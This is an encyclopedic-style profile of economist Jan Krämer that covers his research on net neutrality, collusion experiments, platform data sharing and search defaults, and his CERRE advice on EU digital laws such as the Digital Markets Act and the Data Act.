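# Jan Krämer: career, research and advice on European digital regulation

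## Education and telecommunications research in Karlsruhe, 2000 to 2014

Jan Krämer is a German economist who studies telecommunications and digital markets. He holds the Chair of Internet and Telecommunications Business at the University of Passau and is an academic co-director of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. Most of his work is about when the law should force a company that controls access to customers to open that access to others. His early papers deal with telephone and broadband networks, and his later ones with online platforms. In his University of Passau profile, he contrasts the old telecommunications and energy monopolies, which are regulated, with the large platforms: "these giants of the internet are largely unregulated".

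Many platforms, such as messaging apps, have network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Strong network effects protect the leading firm, so economists study a market's contestability, which is how far a new firm can realistically enter and challenge the leader. Competition law deals with powerful firms case by case and mostly after the fact. An authority has to show that a particular company abused its position, which can take years. Lawmakers can instead set duties in advance, as European countries had long done for telephone networks. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, does this for very large digital platforms. It applies to gatekeepers, the companies that the European Commission designates because many businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. The duties apply to a gatekeeper's core platform services, which are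 types of service listed in the act, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants.

### Karlsruhe, MIT and Boston

Krämer came to economics through engineering. According to his CV on the University of Passau website, he studied industrial engineering at the University of Karlsruhe from 2000 to 2005 and was a visiting student at the Sloan School of Management of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2004 to 2005. His diploma thesis, on a scheduling problem, won the faculty's prize for the year's best thesis. According to CERRE, his degree focused on computer science, telematics and operations research, the mathematics of using scarce resources well. Queues are a common topic in operations research, and one is central to his prize-winning 2012 paper.

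He stayed in Karlsruhe for his doctorate and finished it with distinction in December 2007. Telephone, television and internet companies were entering each other's markets at the time. In his dissertation, *Service Bundling and Quality Competition on Converging Communications Markets*, Krämer used game theory to study how such firms compete when they sell services in bundles and differ in quality. The title of a 2009 article on the same theme refers more specifically to using bundles to "leverage market power", which means extending power over one service into the market for another.

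From April 2008 to September 2014 he led a research group on telecommunications markets in Karlsruhe, whose university became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) during this time. In September and October 2010 he visited Ingo Vogelsang, an economist of telecommunications regulation at Boston University. The two later published experiments on joint investment in regulated networks. In April 2013 KIT awarded him the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, for eight essays on tariffs, prioritization and regulation. A year later he took over the Passau chair, at first as an interim professor.

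### Paying for the fast lane

Net neutrality is the rule that an internet access provider treats all traffic alike and sells no priority to particular content. Under this rule, a video service pays for its own internet connection but nothing to the company that connects its viewers. Large carriers disliked this. Ed Whitacre, the head of AT&T, complained in 2005 that content companies wanted to "use my pipes free, but I ain't going to let them do that".

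Supporters of network neutrality feared that paid priority would push small content firms into a slow lane, and that carriers would keep capacity scarce so they could sell priority. Opponents answered that delay harms internet phone calls far more than e-mail, so treating all traffic identically wastes capacity and keeps delay-sensitive services out of the market. Both arguments are coherent, and which one prevails depends on the size of the effects. Krämer and Wiewiorra (2012) combined them in one model in *Network Neutrality and Congestion Sensitive Content Providers*.

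In the model, content firms can reach customers only through a single access provider, which charges the customers an access fee. Content is free to customers, and content firms earn their income from advertising. Firms differ only in θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures their sensitivity to delay. It is near 0 for an e-mail service and much higher for television streaming. If the average wait is w, a firm earns advertising income on a share 1 − θw of its clicks, at a rate r per click. Firms enter only if they can at least break even, so under neutrality the most delay-sensitive firm to enter has θ = 1/w. With paid priority, any content firm may buy access to the fast lane at the same price per click, and the slow lane stays free.

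The model represents congestion as a standard queue with one server and random arrivals. Without priority, the average wait is 1 divided by spare capacity. If the network can handle 10 requests per unit of time and 8 arrive, the average wait is 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5. If 2 of the 8 move to a fast lane, they queue only behind each other and wait 1/(10 − 2) = 0.125. The wait for the other 6 is that figure multiplied by capacity over spare capacity, or 0.125 × 10/2 = 0.625. The average over all 8 is still 0.5. At a fixed capacity, priority therefore does not reduce the average wait, and supporters of net neutrality are right that the slow lane gets slower. Any gain has to come from shifting delay to firms that are less sensitive to it.

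The size of that gain and who receives it depend on which firms enter and what the access provider charges. The figures below come from Krämer and Wiewiorra's formulas, assuming a capacity of 2, three clicks per customer on each content firm, r = 1, and values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Net neutrality | Paid priority |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the free lane | 2 | 4 |
| Wait in the fast lane | none offered | 1 |
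| Average wait | 2 | 2 |
| Share of possible content firms that are active | 50% | 50% |
| Total advertising income | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Priority fees paid to the access provider | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left for the content firms | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Variety does not change, because the lower delay for the most sensitive firm exactly offsets its priority fee. Total income rises by a third, but the access provider gains more than the whole increase, so content firms as a group earn less than before. Firms in the middle lose most. At θ = 1/6, where a firm is indifferent between the two lanes, profit per click falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Krämer and Wiewiorra acknowledge that no active content firm gains in the short run, which they say largely explains why the debate is so heated. They treat the transfer as neutral for welfare and leave its fairness to policymakers.

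Krämer and Wiewiorra's case for paid priority rests more on the long run, when the access provider chooses its capacity. More capacity brings in content firms that could not have survived before, and these firms want the fast lane because they are the most sensitive to delay. In the example, priority earns the access provider 0.25 per unit of capacity, which gives it a reason to build that it lacks under neutrality. In two earlier models, by Choi and Kim and by Cheng and colleagues, the incentive to invest was stronger under neutrality in a wide range of cases. Those models have exactly two content firms and no entry, so the access provider does better by keeping the network slow and the fast lane valuable. The disagreement is therefore about entry, and Krämer and Wiewiorra have the better model if new services need better networks to enter the market.

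*Network neutrality and congestion sensitive content providers* (Krämer and Wiewiorra, 2009), an earlier version of the 2012 paper, concluded that paid priority does not promote entry by new delay-sensitive firms, because the access provider can take so much of the gain. The 2012 paper keeps this as a short-run result and adds the investment effect.

The assumption that θ is evenly spread also matters a lot. If delay-sensitive firms are relatively common, they crowd the fast lane, fewer content firms enter than under neutrality, and the short-run welfare gain probably disappears. If they are very rare, the access provider may again prefer scarce capacity, since it has to make the fast lane attractive to firms that hardly need it. Krämer and Wiewiorra expect their investment result to hold when sensitive and insensitive firms are roughly in balance, but they do not measure whether this is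 true of the real internet.

The most serious objection is that the access provider might deliberately degrade the free lane. Krämer and Wiewiorra consider the extreme case, in which the free lane becomes useless and every content firm must pay. Fewer firms enter, and welfare falls below its level under neutrality. The access provider can still profit from this if customers do not care too much about variety. In the example above, if customers value variety at the same rate r, the share of active content firms falls from 50 to about 37 percent and the access provider earns slightly more. Making the free lane useless stops being profitable once customers value variety at more than roughly 1.14 times r.

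They reply that regulators should leave the fast lane legal and regulate the quality of the free lane, through either transparency duties or a minimum standard for free traffic. That minimum is hard to set. If free traffic had to move as fast as it would under neutrality, the access provider in the paper's example would have to double its capacity. The paper shows that such a rule can improve welfare, have no effect, or force too much investment. The argument for paid priority therefore requires a regulator who can observe the free lane closely and choose a sensible minimum, a demanding task for agencies that were also supposed to be spared a ban.

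Krämer and Wiewiorra also respond to the objection that few households face a single provider. They argue that competition changes less than one might expect, because a household normally uses one access provider at a time, and that company is the only route to the household however many rivals it has. Krämer returned to this idea in his later work on platforms. Bourreau, Kourandi and Valletti modelled two competing networks in *Net Neutrality with Competing Internet Platforms* and also found more investment and more content innovation with paid priority than under neutrality.

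The German Academic Association for Business Research gave the 2012 paper its young talent award in 2013. That year, KIT and the Helmholtz Association nominated Krämer for the German Research Foundation's Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize. Lawmakers took the opposite approach to the paper. *Not on my network! App exclusion and the net neutrality debate* (Gautier and Broos, 2015) reported that by early 2015 the Dutch authority had issued its first fines under a national neutrality law, against KPN and Vodafone, and the US regulator had approved new rules to preserve neutrality.

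### Exclusive content and a divided internet

Supporters of neutrality also made an argument that economists had largely not examined. Lee and Wu had predicted that if access providers could charge content firms for delivery, the two sides would start to bargain over exclusive deals, and the internet would break into several internets with different content. Kourandi, Krämer and Valletti (2014) tested this prediction with a model in *Net Neutrality, Exclusivity Contracts and Internet Fragmentation*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They had reason to doubt it, because Verizon had agreed to pay $1 billion over four years for exclusive smartphone streaming of certain American football games when content firms paid no delivery fees.

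The model has two access providers and two content firms. The access providers first offer an exclusive contract to the more popular content firm, then to the other one, and either side may pay the other. The providers then set their prices, and customers choose a network. A content firm that signs loses the rival network's customers. But if the two content firms sign with different networks, each has exclusive access to its audience and can charge advertisers *a* times the normal rate *r*, where *a* is greater than 1.

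Suppose, for example, that each firm's content is worth 1 to a customer, the two together are worth 2, and the strength of customers' preference for one network over the other is 1. Suppose also that a sole outlet earns double the normal rate, so a = 2. With no delivery fee, both content firms go exclusive if r is below 0.83, one does if r is between 0.83 and 1.17, and neither does above that. A delivery fee of 0.2 raises the two limits to 1.43 and 1.77. Fees therefore make a divided internet more likely, as Lee and Wu argued, but banning them does not prevent one. Once a reaches 4 in this example, both firms go exclusive whatever the fee, even if the law also bans payments for exclusivity.

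Customers are always best off when every network carries everything. The best arrangement for total welfare depends on a. The two firms together earn 2r from advertising when both are available everywhere, and ar when each is exclusive to half the market. Up to a = 2, exclusivity adds nothing to advertising income and takes content away from people, so an open internet is best. Above 2, the extra advertising income can outweigh the loss. Kourandi and colleagues conclude that a regulator who cares about consumers should ban exclusive contracts directly, which is simpler than policing fees. Higher advertising rates may not deserve the same weight as lost content, and giving them less weight strengthens the case for a direct ban.

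The basic model takes the delivery fee as given, for example because a regulator sets it. In *Net Neutrality and Internet Fragmentation*, D'Annunzio and Russo let the access providers set the fee and found that they may do so in order to divide the internet. This makes a fee ban look more useful. Kourandi and colleagues also analysed a version where access providers choose the fee, and report that their main results still hold.

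### How many competitors are enough

These models fix the number of networks at one or two, but regulators had to decide how many to insist on because mobile operators across Europe were merging. In Germany, the merger of E-Plus and O2 cut the number of network operators from four to three. One worry about such mergers is tacit collusion, where firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Tacit collusion leaves no cartel contract for a court to punish. It is also very hard to identify in market data because nobody knows what the competitive price would have been, whereas the experimenter in a laboratory knows that price.

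*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines a statistical analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants in all. Horstmann's doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), which Krämer supervised, describes the method. Students play firms that set either prices or quantities, and they meet the same rivals throughout. Their behaviour scores 0 if it matches what theory predicts for a single round, and 1 if they jointly behave like a monopolist. With two price-setting firms, the theoretical price is 25 and the monopoly price 50, so a price of 40 scores (40 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0.6.

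Part of the data came from sessions in Karlsruhe in late 2014, in which 240 students played for cash. They could not see or talk to each other, and they wore ear protectors to block the sound of mouse clicks. They still colluded. When they set prices in 60 separate rounds, pairs reached an average score of 0.86 and groups of three reached 0.66.

The effect of going from four firms to three, the change that mattered for the mergers, was harder to establish. A first working paper found no loss of competition, and a notice on the chair's website, the University of Passau's *Working paper on intensity of competition in telecommunications markets*, pointed to its relevance for the E-Plus and O2 deal. Horstmann still reported in 2016 that markets with three and four firms were equally competitive. The 2018 article abandoned the working paper's result and found that collusion falls strictly from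 two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms are alike or different and whether they set prices or quantities. This reverses the advice for a merger authority.

In a later study, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) varied the number of firms while holding the incentive to collude constant. They found that the number of firms then no longer affected average output or profit. In real markets a merger usually changes both the number of firms and the incentive to collude, so it can still do the harm that Horstmann and colleagues describe. But the finding gives authorities a reason to consider incentives as well as the number of firms.

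Horstmann's thesis also includes an experiment on network access, in which two network owners sell to customers and compete to supply a reseller that has no network of its own. Wholesale competition could make collusion easier, with wholesale and retail prices even above the monopoly level, although one would expect a second supplier to lower the reseller's costs. Customers may therefore be worse off with two unregulated suppliers of access than with one. A ban on squeezing the reseller's margin did not lower prices, but a simple rule that made the owners commit to their wholesale prices reduced collusion substantially.

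## The Passau chair and research on data and market power, since 2014

Krämer held an interim post in Passau from April to September 2014, then took over the chair permanently. His University of Passau CV lists two full professorships he turned down, at Potsdam in 2014 and Duisburg-Essen in 2015.

In Passau his interest moved from the networks that carry content to the platforms that organise it. The title of a 2018 article with Easley and Guo, *From Network Neutrality to Data Neutrality*, reflects this change. In the net neutrality papers, an access provider has power because it is the only route to a household, whereas in much of the Passau work a platform's power comes from knowing more about users than its rivals do.

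### The chair, Daniel Schnurr and the research training group

The chair belongs to information systems, a discipline between business and computer science, but Krämer prefers to call his field "information systems economics". In *Designing competition in digital markets*, the University of Passau's portrait of the chair, he calls modelling "the gift of economists", meaning that it reduces a complicated system to the few effects that decide the outcome. His group models mostly with game theory and also runs laboratory experiments and simulations. Many of his topics come from Brussels, where he can see which questions the policy debate leaves open. He is wary of regulating by reflex, saying "we want to improve things; not make them worse".

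Public research funders pay for much of the work, but Deutsche Telekom also financed two of his projects. The first ran from 2012 to 2014, and the second, on the regulation of digital content and services, from 2015 to 2017. As a network operator, Deutsche Telekom has an interest in how strictly the law treats online services that compete with its calls and text messages. The funding is a small concern for the results, since anyone can check the algebra of a published model, but it could more easily influence which questions a chair takes up.

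Daniel Schnurr is Krämer's most frequent co-author on data. They started with telecommunications, publishing a survey of open access rules for networks in 2014 and later the collusion experiments with Horstmann. Schnurr became an assistant professor in Passau and led Data Policies, a junior research group that worked closely with the chair and was funded by the Bavarian science ministry. According to the University of Passau, the group's project "Data Neutrality & Open Access" covered platform regulation and the data strategies available to established firms and start-ups. Krämer and Schnurr's main article on data as a barrier to entry came out of this project.

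Krämer and Schnurr were among the nine supervisors of a larger programme, the research training group "Digital Platform Ecosystems". The German Research Foundation (DFG) approved it in November 2021, after Krämer and the management scholar Andreas König had spent three years planning it, according to the University of Passau's *New DFG Research Training Group to be established at the University* (2021). The DFG granted EUR 5.4 million over four and a half years, starting in October 2022. Schnurr's participation had ended that July, according to the DFG's project record, *GRK 2720*.

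The group trains doctoral researchers from economics, management, marketing, information systems and communication science. Its three research areas are data sharing between a platform, the companies that depend on it and its users; organisation and innovation around platforms; and platforms' effects on society and politics. By early 2026 it had 20 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Krämer was its spokesperson (the director of a DFG group) until October 2024, when König took over. Krämer has been co-spokesperson since.

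On 16 November 2026 the DFG extended the group from 2027 to 2031. idw's *A critical perspective on digital platforms* (2026) describes the new programme, which focuses more on the harm platforms can do, including disinformation and unfulfilled promises of development in poorer countries. The programme also covers federated platforms, which no single company runs, and whether they allow more competition.

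### Why websites share data with Facebook

Many websites let visitors sign in with a Facebook account. Visitors avoid another registration, and the website receives data about their background and behaviour. In return, Facebook can track what they do on the website. A website funded by advertising therefore shares data with a competitor, because Facebook sells advertising too. In *Winners, Losers, and Facebook*, Krämer, Schnurr and Wohlfarth (2018) examined why websites nevertheless accept this arrangement. The study, which appeared in print in 2019, was part of the thesis of Michael Wohlfarth, Krämer's doctoral student.

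The players are several websites that serve the same special interest, such as sports news, and a large platform with a mixed audience. The websites compete with each other for users and with the platform for advertisers. A sportswear company, for example, can advertise on a sports site or on a social network and will prefer whichever reaches the right customers.

A sports site needs little data to place a sportswear advertisement well, because its readers are already interested in sport. Facebook has a more varied audience, so learning which of its users read sports news helps it a lot. Sharing this data through Facebook's login therefore erodes the site's main advantage in advertising. The site may still adopt the login, because better personalisation attracts users from a rival site. Once the rival adopts it too, the site loses its advantage in attracting users, while the loss in advertising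 remains.

In an invented example, two sports sites each earn 10 without the login. If only one adopts it, that site earns 12 and the other 6. If both adopt it, each earns 8. Each site earns more by adopting, whatever its rival does (12 rather than 10, or 8 rather than 6), so both adopt and each earns 8 instead of 10.

*Trapped in the Data-Sharing Dilemma*, a short version for managers that Krämer and his co-authors published in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains when this happens. The login is most tempting, and most harmful, when the platform's data gives a website a large advantage in competing for users. Websites that hardly compete for users can fall into the same trap, because each wants to target advertisements better than the other. A website can escape if it makes something from the data that its rivals cannot copy, as a music service with unusually good recommendations might.

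Two other services work in a similar way. Google's Accelerated Mobile Pages made news pages load faster and gave them a prominent place in search results, but Google received the connection data. The researchers predict that this always creates a dilemma for websites funded only by advertising. Fulfillment by Amazon handles shipping for merchants, and Amazon learns which products sell, even outside its own marketplace. Krämer compares this to "a large testing ground": the merchants take the risk of trying out products, and Amazon can add the successful ones to its own range. A DFG grant from 2020 to 2022 let him study such exchanges of services for data more generally.

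Users often gain from this, at least if they care more about convenience than privacy. That is a problem for competition law, which traditionally focuses on higher prices. In the University of Passau's *Why digital platforms pose a challenge for market regulation*, Krämer points out that a dominant position in a digital market at first harms the businesses that depend on the platform rather than consumers. Consumers may lose later if those businesses can no longer pay for good content, but an authority would have to act before that damage is visible.

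The size of the effect in practice is less clear. *The competitive impact of single sign on and login services*, published by the German telecommunications research institute WIK, reports a survey in which almost 60 percent of social login users used Facebook's. These Facebook login users made up only about 7 percent of everyone surveyed, so roughly 12 percent used any social login. If so few visitors want the button, a website loses little by leaving it out. The theory fits best where social logins are popular, or where the advertising data is reason enough for a website to adopt one.

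Krämer and his co-authors advise websites to build their own shared login or find partners that do not sell advertising. Allianz, Daimler, Deutsche Bank and other German companies announced a joint login platform in 2017. OpenID, an open alternative, already existed but had not caught on. Websites evidently find it hard to coordinate even when they would all benefit, which is a reason to consider regulation.

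### Data as a barrier to entry

A website can refuse the Facebook login, but a new search engine has a worse problem because it needs data from users it does not have yet. More users yield more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. Economists call this loop a data-driven network effect.

In *Big Data and Digital Markets Contestability*, Krämer and Schnurr (2022) developed a theory of harm from this loop, an account of how competition suffers that a regulator can use to justify intervening. In their theory, an incumbent with a lot of user data faces entrants with very little. The loop can tip the market, so that nearly all users end up with one company even if an entrant has a better algorithm. Data from one service can also give the incumbent a head start in another. Krämer and Schnurr conclude that this would justify setting duties in advance to give access to data.

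In CERRE's *The role of data for digital markets contestability* (2020), the report behind the article, Krämer and Schnurr had already found that detailed user data matters especially for new search terms. They also accepted that data has diminishing returns. For example, a search engine that has processed a query a million times gains almost no information from the next user who types it. The standard objection is that an entrant might therefore need only a modest amount of data to compete.

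An example shows why both points can be true. In this example, a search engine's error on a query is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times its own users have made that query. This formula is a common rule of thumb from statistics and does not come from Krämer and Schnurr. The leader has 90 percent of users and the entrant has 1 percent.

| | Query asked 10,000 times | Query asked 100 times |
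|---|---|---|
| Leader's observations | 9,000 | 90 |
| Leader's error | about 1% | about 11% |
| Entrant's observations | 100 | 1 |
| Entrant's error | 10% | 100% |

More data brings diminishing returns on each query. On the common one, doubling the leader's data would improve its result by only 0.3 percentage points. But the entrant's result on the rare query is useless, and people who get useless results go back to the leader. The strength of the barrier therefore depends on how many searches are rare or new. It also depends on how much a search engine can learn from similar queries, which the formula leaves out. An engine that generalises well needs fewer observations of each query, which would help the entrant most.

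Diminishing returns also make partial sharing more effective. If the leader has to hand over a random tenth of its data, the entrant has 10 observations of the rare query, and its error falls from 100 to 32 percent. This closes about three quarters of the gap, but the leader is still well ahead at 11 percent. The 2020 report similarly concluded that forced sharing would not stop dominant firms from benefiting from their greater access to data.

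Krämer and Schnurr therefore want policy mainly to help companies enter niches and grow, rather than to create a second company that matches the incumbent everywhere. In the illustration, if a specialist wins half of the people who ask the rare query, it and the leader each have 50 observations and an error of 14 percent. A niche is easier because the specialist needs only 50 users for this, not half the market. It can then move into neighbouring subjects, and access to the incumbent's data would make each step easier. This aim is realistic but modest, and may disappoint a regulator who wants a full rival to the leading search engine.

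Privacy is the more difficult objection, because the entrant most needs data on rare queries, which are also the most likely to reveal who typed them. If a regulator made the leader share all its data on queries that people have asked at least 1,000 times, but none on rarer ones, the entrant's error would drop from 10 to about 1 percent on the common query and stay at 100 percent on the rare one. Any such threshold involves a trade-off, since it protects people by withholding the data that would help competition most.

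### Sharing data or keeping it apart

Regulators can also reduce the incumbent's advantage without giving anyone else its data. Under data siloing, a company may not combine data across services, so it could not, for example, use search histories to improve its shopping service. In *Regulating Digital Platform Ecosystems through Data Sharing and Data Siloing* (2025), Krämer and Shekhar compared the effects of siloing and forced sharing on innovation and welfare when a platform's algorithms learn from the data of a whole group of services. An earlier version, from 2021, had a third author, Krämer's doctoral student Janina Hofmann.

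The same error formula shows roughly what is at stake, though the numbers are again only an illustration and do not come from Krämer and Shekhar's model. In this example, a platform has 900 useful observations from its main service and 100 from a new one. A specialist that competes only with the new service has 100 of its own. Under forced sharing, the platform must share the 900 observations from its main service with the specialist.

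| | Platform's error in the new service | Specialist's error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.2% | 10% |
| Siloing | 10% | 10% |
| Sharing | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Both rules put the competitors on an equal footing, siloing by making the platform's service worse and sharing by making the specialist's better. Given these numbers, users should prefer sharing unless they mind a second company having their data. Siloing is easier to reconcile with privacy because no other company receives the data and the platform can do less with it.

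The comparison becomes harder when firms also choose how much to invest. Without any rule, a specialist that doubles its own data from 100 to 200 observations cuts its error from 10 to 7.1 percent. If it already has the platform's 900 observations as well, the same 100 extra observations cut its error only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent. Sharing may therefore help the specialist enter the market but give it little reason to improve afterwards. The platform may also invest less in its main service if the resulting data helps a competitor. Siloing may reduce that investment too, since the platform can no longer use the data in its other services.

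The 2020 report partly answers this by noting that data is often a by-product of use. A search engine records clicks when people search, and it would still have reason to attract users if it had to share those records. Sharing by-products should weaken incentives much less than sharing data that a company paid to collect, such as photographs for a street map. This suggests that a sharing duty should cover clicks and searches first, although these are among the most private data a platform has.

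### Preset search engines

Default settings affect who gets data in the first place, before it can be shared or siloed. Most phones and browsers come with a preset search engine, and many people never change it. Bhargava, Krämer and Wipusanawan studied the consequences in *Competition and innovation by search engines in the presence of preset defaults* (2024). In their game-theoretic model, firms compete and innovate in a market that may have network effects, and one firm's product is the default.

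A default can make one of two equally good search engines more accurate than the other. Suppose 100 people ask a rare query. If they split evenly, each engine has 50 observations and, by the same formula, an error of 14 percent. If 60 of them instead keep the default and the other 40 split evenly, the default engine has 80 observations and an error of 11 percent, while its rival has 20 and an error of 22 percent. Some of the 40 who chose an engine will then have a reason to switch to the default, and the gap widens as they do.

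According to the chair's summary on a University of Passau news page, *New CERRE publication by Prof. Krämer and Prof. Bostoen* (2025), defaults make competition less intense, but their effect on innovation is ambiguous and depends on how important network effects are and how strong each firm is. The effect could be positive or negative because a company that keeps its passive users whatever it does has less reason to improve but more data to improve with. Its rival has fewer users to win, but each is worth more if their data makes the service better.

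A regulator who bans preset defaults can therefore expect more competition in the short run, but not necessarily better search engines. Applying one rule to every market is also risky, because a ban could encourage innovation where two firms are similarly strong and discourage it where one is far ahead, or the reverse. A regulator would need to know the firms' relative strength before promising users more than a freer choice.

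## CERRE and advice on European digital law, since 2017

The conclusions of Krämer's models often depend on a condition that someone in government has to check, such as how far ahead the leading search engine is. Since 2017 he has brought this work to Brussels mainly through CERRE, writing reports for the people who draft and enforce the rules. These reports have to make a recommendation even where the economics is unsettled.

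### A think tank of regulators, companies and universities

Bruno Liebhaberg founded CERRE in 2010 with 14 organisations. According to CERRE's *From Vision to Impact*, he had concluded that liberalised markets need strong regulators just as natural monopolies do, and that a research centre should support those regulators. CERRE's members, now close to 60, are regulatory authorities, companies and university centres. It works on energy and transport as well as digital markets.

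Members pay an annual fee and can suggest research topics. They can also join a project's steering committee, where they supply data and comment on drafts, according to *Shaping Policy and Regulation for Competitive and Green Democracies* (2026), CERRE's document for prospective members. About 30 academics from European universities write the reports. An academic director and five co-directors, including Krämer, are responsible for scientific quality. They share the final say over a report's content with its lead academic and CERRE's director general.

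Krämer became co-director of CERRE between December 2017, when a CERRE report listed him as a research fellow, and June 2020, when another listed him as a joint academic director. His CV does not give a date for the appointment.

Alexandre de Streel, a professor of European law at the University of Namur, is the academic director and runs CERRE's digital research programme. CERRE's *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* page also lists him as a visiting professor at the College of Europe and Sciences Po Paris. He succeeded Liebhaberg as chair of the expert group that advised the European Commission on online platforms. His reports with Krämer combine a lawyer's account of what existing rules already forbid with an economist's account of the harm that remains.

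### Selling the top place

By 2017, French and German authorities had suggested that platforms should have to treat businesses equally, much as access providers must treat traffic equally under net neutrality. In *Internet Platforms and Non-Discrimination*, Krämer, Schnurr and de Streel (2017) examined two practices that such a rule would restrict. A platform may sell a prominent position to the highest bidder or give it to its own service.

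Their review of the economic literature found that paid prominence is often good for consumers when sellers differ mainly in quality. The intuition is that a better product turns more visitors into customers, so its maker can bid more for the top place. When sellers differ mainly in price, paid prominence may instead harm consumers, perhaps because the highest bidder is then the seller with the highest margin. Small and low-quality providers lose in both cases, which could reduce variety over time. A platform that also owns one of the competing services can cause further losses.

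The report concluded that this was too little to justify a general ban in advance. It conceded that the long-run case might be stronger, but said the research to support it was missing. This places the burden of proof on the regulator, though someone who thinks lost variety is hard to restore could reasonably place it on the platform.

Krämer and his co-authors preferred to make existing law work better. They wanted authorities to exchange confidential information and to order temporary measures more often during a case. They also discussed one new duty, for the largest platforms only, under which the Commission would continuously collect data on how these platforms award prominence, including bids, quality scores and click rates. Platforms might behave better because the Commission had the data. Krämer and his co-authors would have tried self-regulation or co-regulation first.

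EU law has since gone further in some respects. A 2019 regulation makes platforms and search engines of all sizes disclose the main factors behind their rankings. The DMA forbids gatekeepers to rank their own services above those of rivals. This is an advance ban, but a much narrower one than the report had rejected. The Commission can demand data and algorithms from gatekeepers, but the DMA does not create the continuous collection of ranking data that the report proposed.

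### Taking data along

Data portability is a user's right to move their data from one service to another. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has granted this right since 2018, but two years later there was little sign that people used it. Krämer, the computer scientist Pierre Senellart (École Normale Supérieure, Paris) and de Streel examined the legal, technical and economic reasons in *Making data portability more effective for the digital economy* (2020).

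One problem is which data the right covers. A music service, for example, holds playlists that a user typed in, a record of the songs the user skipped, and a guess that the user likes jazz. Europe's data protection authorities think the right covers the playlists and the skips but not the guess. Companies did not routinely include tracking and click data in the files users could download, and it was unclear whether judges would accept the authorities' broad reading. A rival music service would learn much more from the skips than from the playlists. In an article based on the report, Krämer recommended that portability cover such observed behaviour (CERRE, 2020).

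Another problem is that a downloaded file is out of date as soon as the user plays another song. EU payment rules already required banks to let customers give another company continuous access to their account data through a software interface. The report's chapter on improvements considers a similar right for other services, along with clearer scope and stricter enforcement. It also considers how to support personal information management systems, which gather a person's data from many companies and pass it on as the person wishes. These systems lacked common standards and a sustainable way to earn money.

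A chat history or photo album also contains information about the user's friends. Krämer and his co-authors conclude that these friends would have to consent to a transfer as well, which makes portability much more complicated. The problem is worst for social networks, where users who take all their photos with them still leave their friends behind. Portability should therefore help most where people stay with a service because of their own history on it, as with music, rather than because of their contacts.

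The DMA requires gatekeepers to give users free, continuous and real-time access to data they provided or generated through their activity. This matches the report's ideas on timing and Krämer's on scope, but only for gatekeepers. The match does not prove that either influenced the DMA, since the banking rules had already given lawmakers a model.

### Two assessments of the DMA proposal

The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020. Krämer co-wrote two CERRE assessments of it, one in January 2021 and a longer one that May. The second, *Making the Digital Markets Act more resilient and effective* by de Streel, Feasey and colleagues (2021), discussed who should count as a gatekeeper, which duties would work and who should enforce them.

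It compared the proposal with telecommunications law, Krämer's original field. Before regulating a telephone company, an authority has to define a market, show that competition law alone cannot fix it, and show that the company has significant power there. The DMA skips the market definition and lists the core platform services itself. The Commission then asks whether a provider has a large impact on the EU market, controls an important gateway between businesses and users, and has a lasting position. Very large providers are presumed to meet these criteria, but they can rebut the presumption because businesses do not always depend on a big service.

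A fixed list saves time but can leave out new kinds of service. The proposal listed eight kinds, and the final act added web browsers and virtual assistants, making ten.

The Commission designates gatekeepers service by service. De Streel and his co-authors gave the example of Facebook, whose social network might qualify even if its marketplace did not. The Commission designated both in 2023 and withdrew the marketplace's designation in 2025.

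CERRE's academics also wanted the Commission to be able to exclude particular commercial services that fall within a designated core platform service. The final act is more rigid and has no such general power. It allows the suspension of a duty that threatens the economic viability of a gatekeeper's EU business, and exemptions for public health and public security.

Krämer raised this rigidity again in 2024, telling the university's press office that the DMA's specific orders to gatekeepers "come at a price" because technology may change faster than the orders. He leads part of a three-year project on this problem at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation.

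### Data from connected machines

The Data Act, a 2023 EU law, gives people and companies access to the data generated by their connected products, such as cars and factory machines. They can also have the manufacturer share it with another company. Krämer wrote a CERRE report on these data-sharing duties in November 2022, while the law was still a proposal, and another in 2023 with Colangelo, Richter and Schnurr. The title of the first report refers to improving the economic effectiveness of the proposed duties, which suggests that he accepted the aim but doubted the design. A working paper he wrote with Petropoulos has a more pointed subtitle, *The Unintended Consequences of the Data Act*.

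Such a duty could discourage manufacturers from collecting data. In an invented example, a tractor maker pays 100 for sensors in each tractor and earns 150 from repairs that the sensor data makes possible. If it has to share the data and loses half the repairs to independent workshops, it earns only 75, which is less than the sensors cost, so it no longer has a reason to fit them. Farmers would get cheaper repairs on old tractors, but new ones would produce less data to share. The risk is smaller when the machine needs the sensors to run anyway, because the data is then a by-product.

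The final Data Act deals with part of this. A company that receives the data may not use it to build a competing product, and the manufacturer can ask that company for reasonable compensation. In the example, a fee of 25 or more per tractor would again give the manufacturer a reason to fit the sensors. Independent workshops may still compete for the repairs, which is a main purpose of the law.

### How linking messengers can hurt a small one

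In a 2022 CERRE report with Marc Bourreau, a fellow co-director, and Miriam Buiten, Krämer argued that interoperability between large and small messengers may not help competition. Interoperability is the ability of separate services, or of a service and a device, to work together. The DMA requires WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to let their users exchange messages with users of smaller messengers. The usual argument for this is that a new messenger no longer has to persuade everyone's friends to move.

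The objection starts from the fact that people can install several messengers. As Haimerl (2024) summarises it in *Passau team studying unintended consequences of regulating digital markets*, someone who can reach a small messenger's users through WhatsApp has no need to install the small one. The small messenger then "loses direct access to customers".

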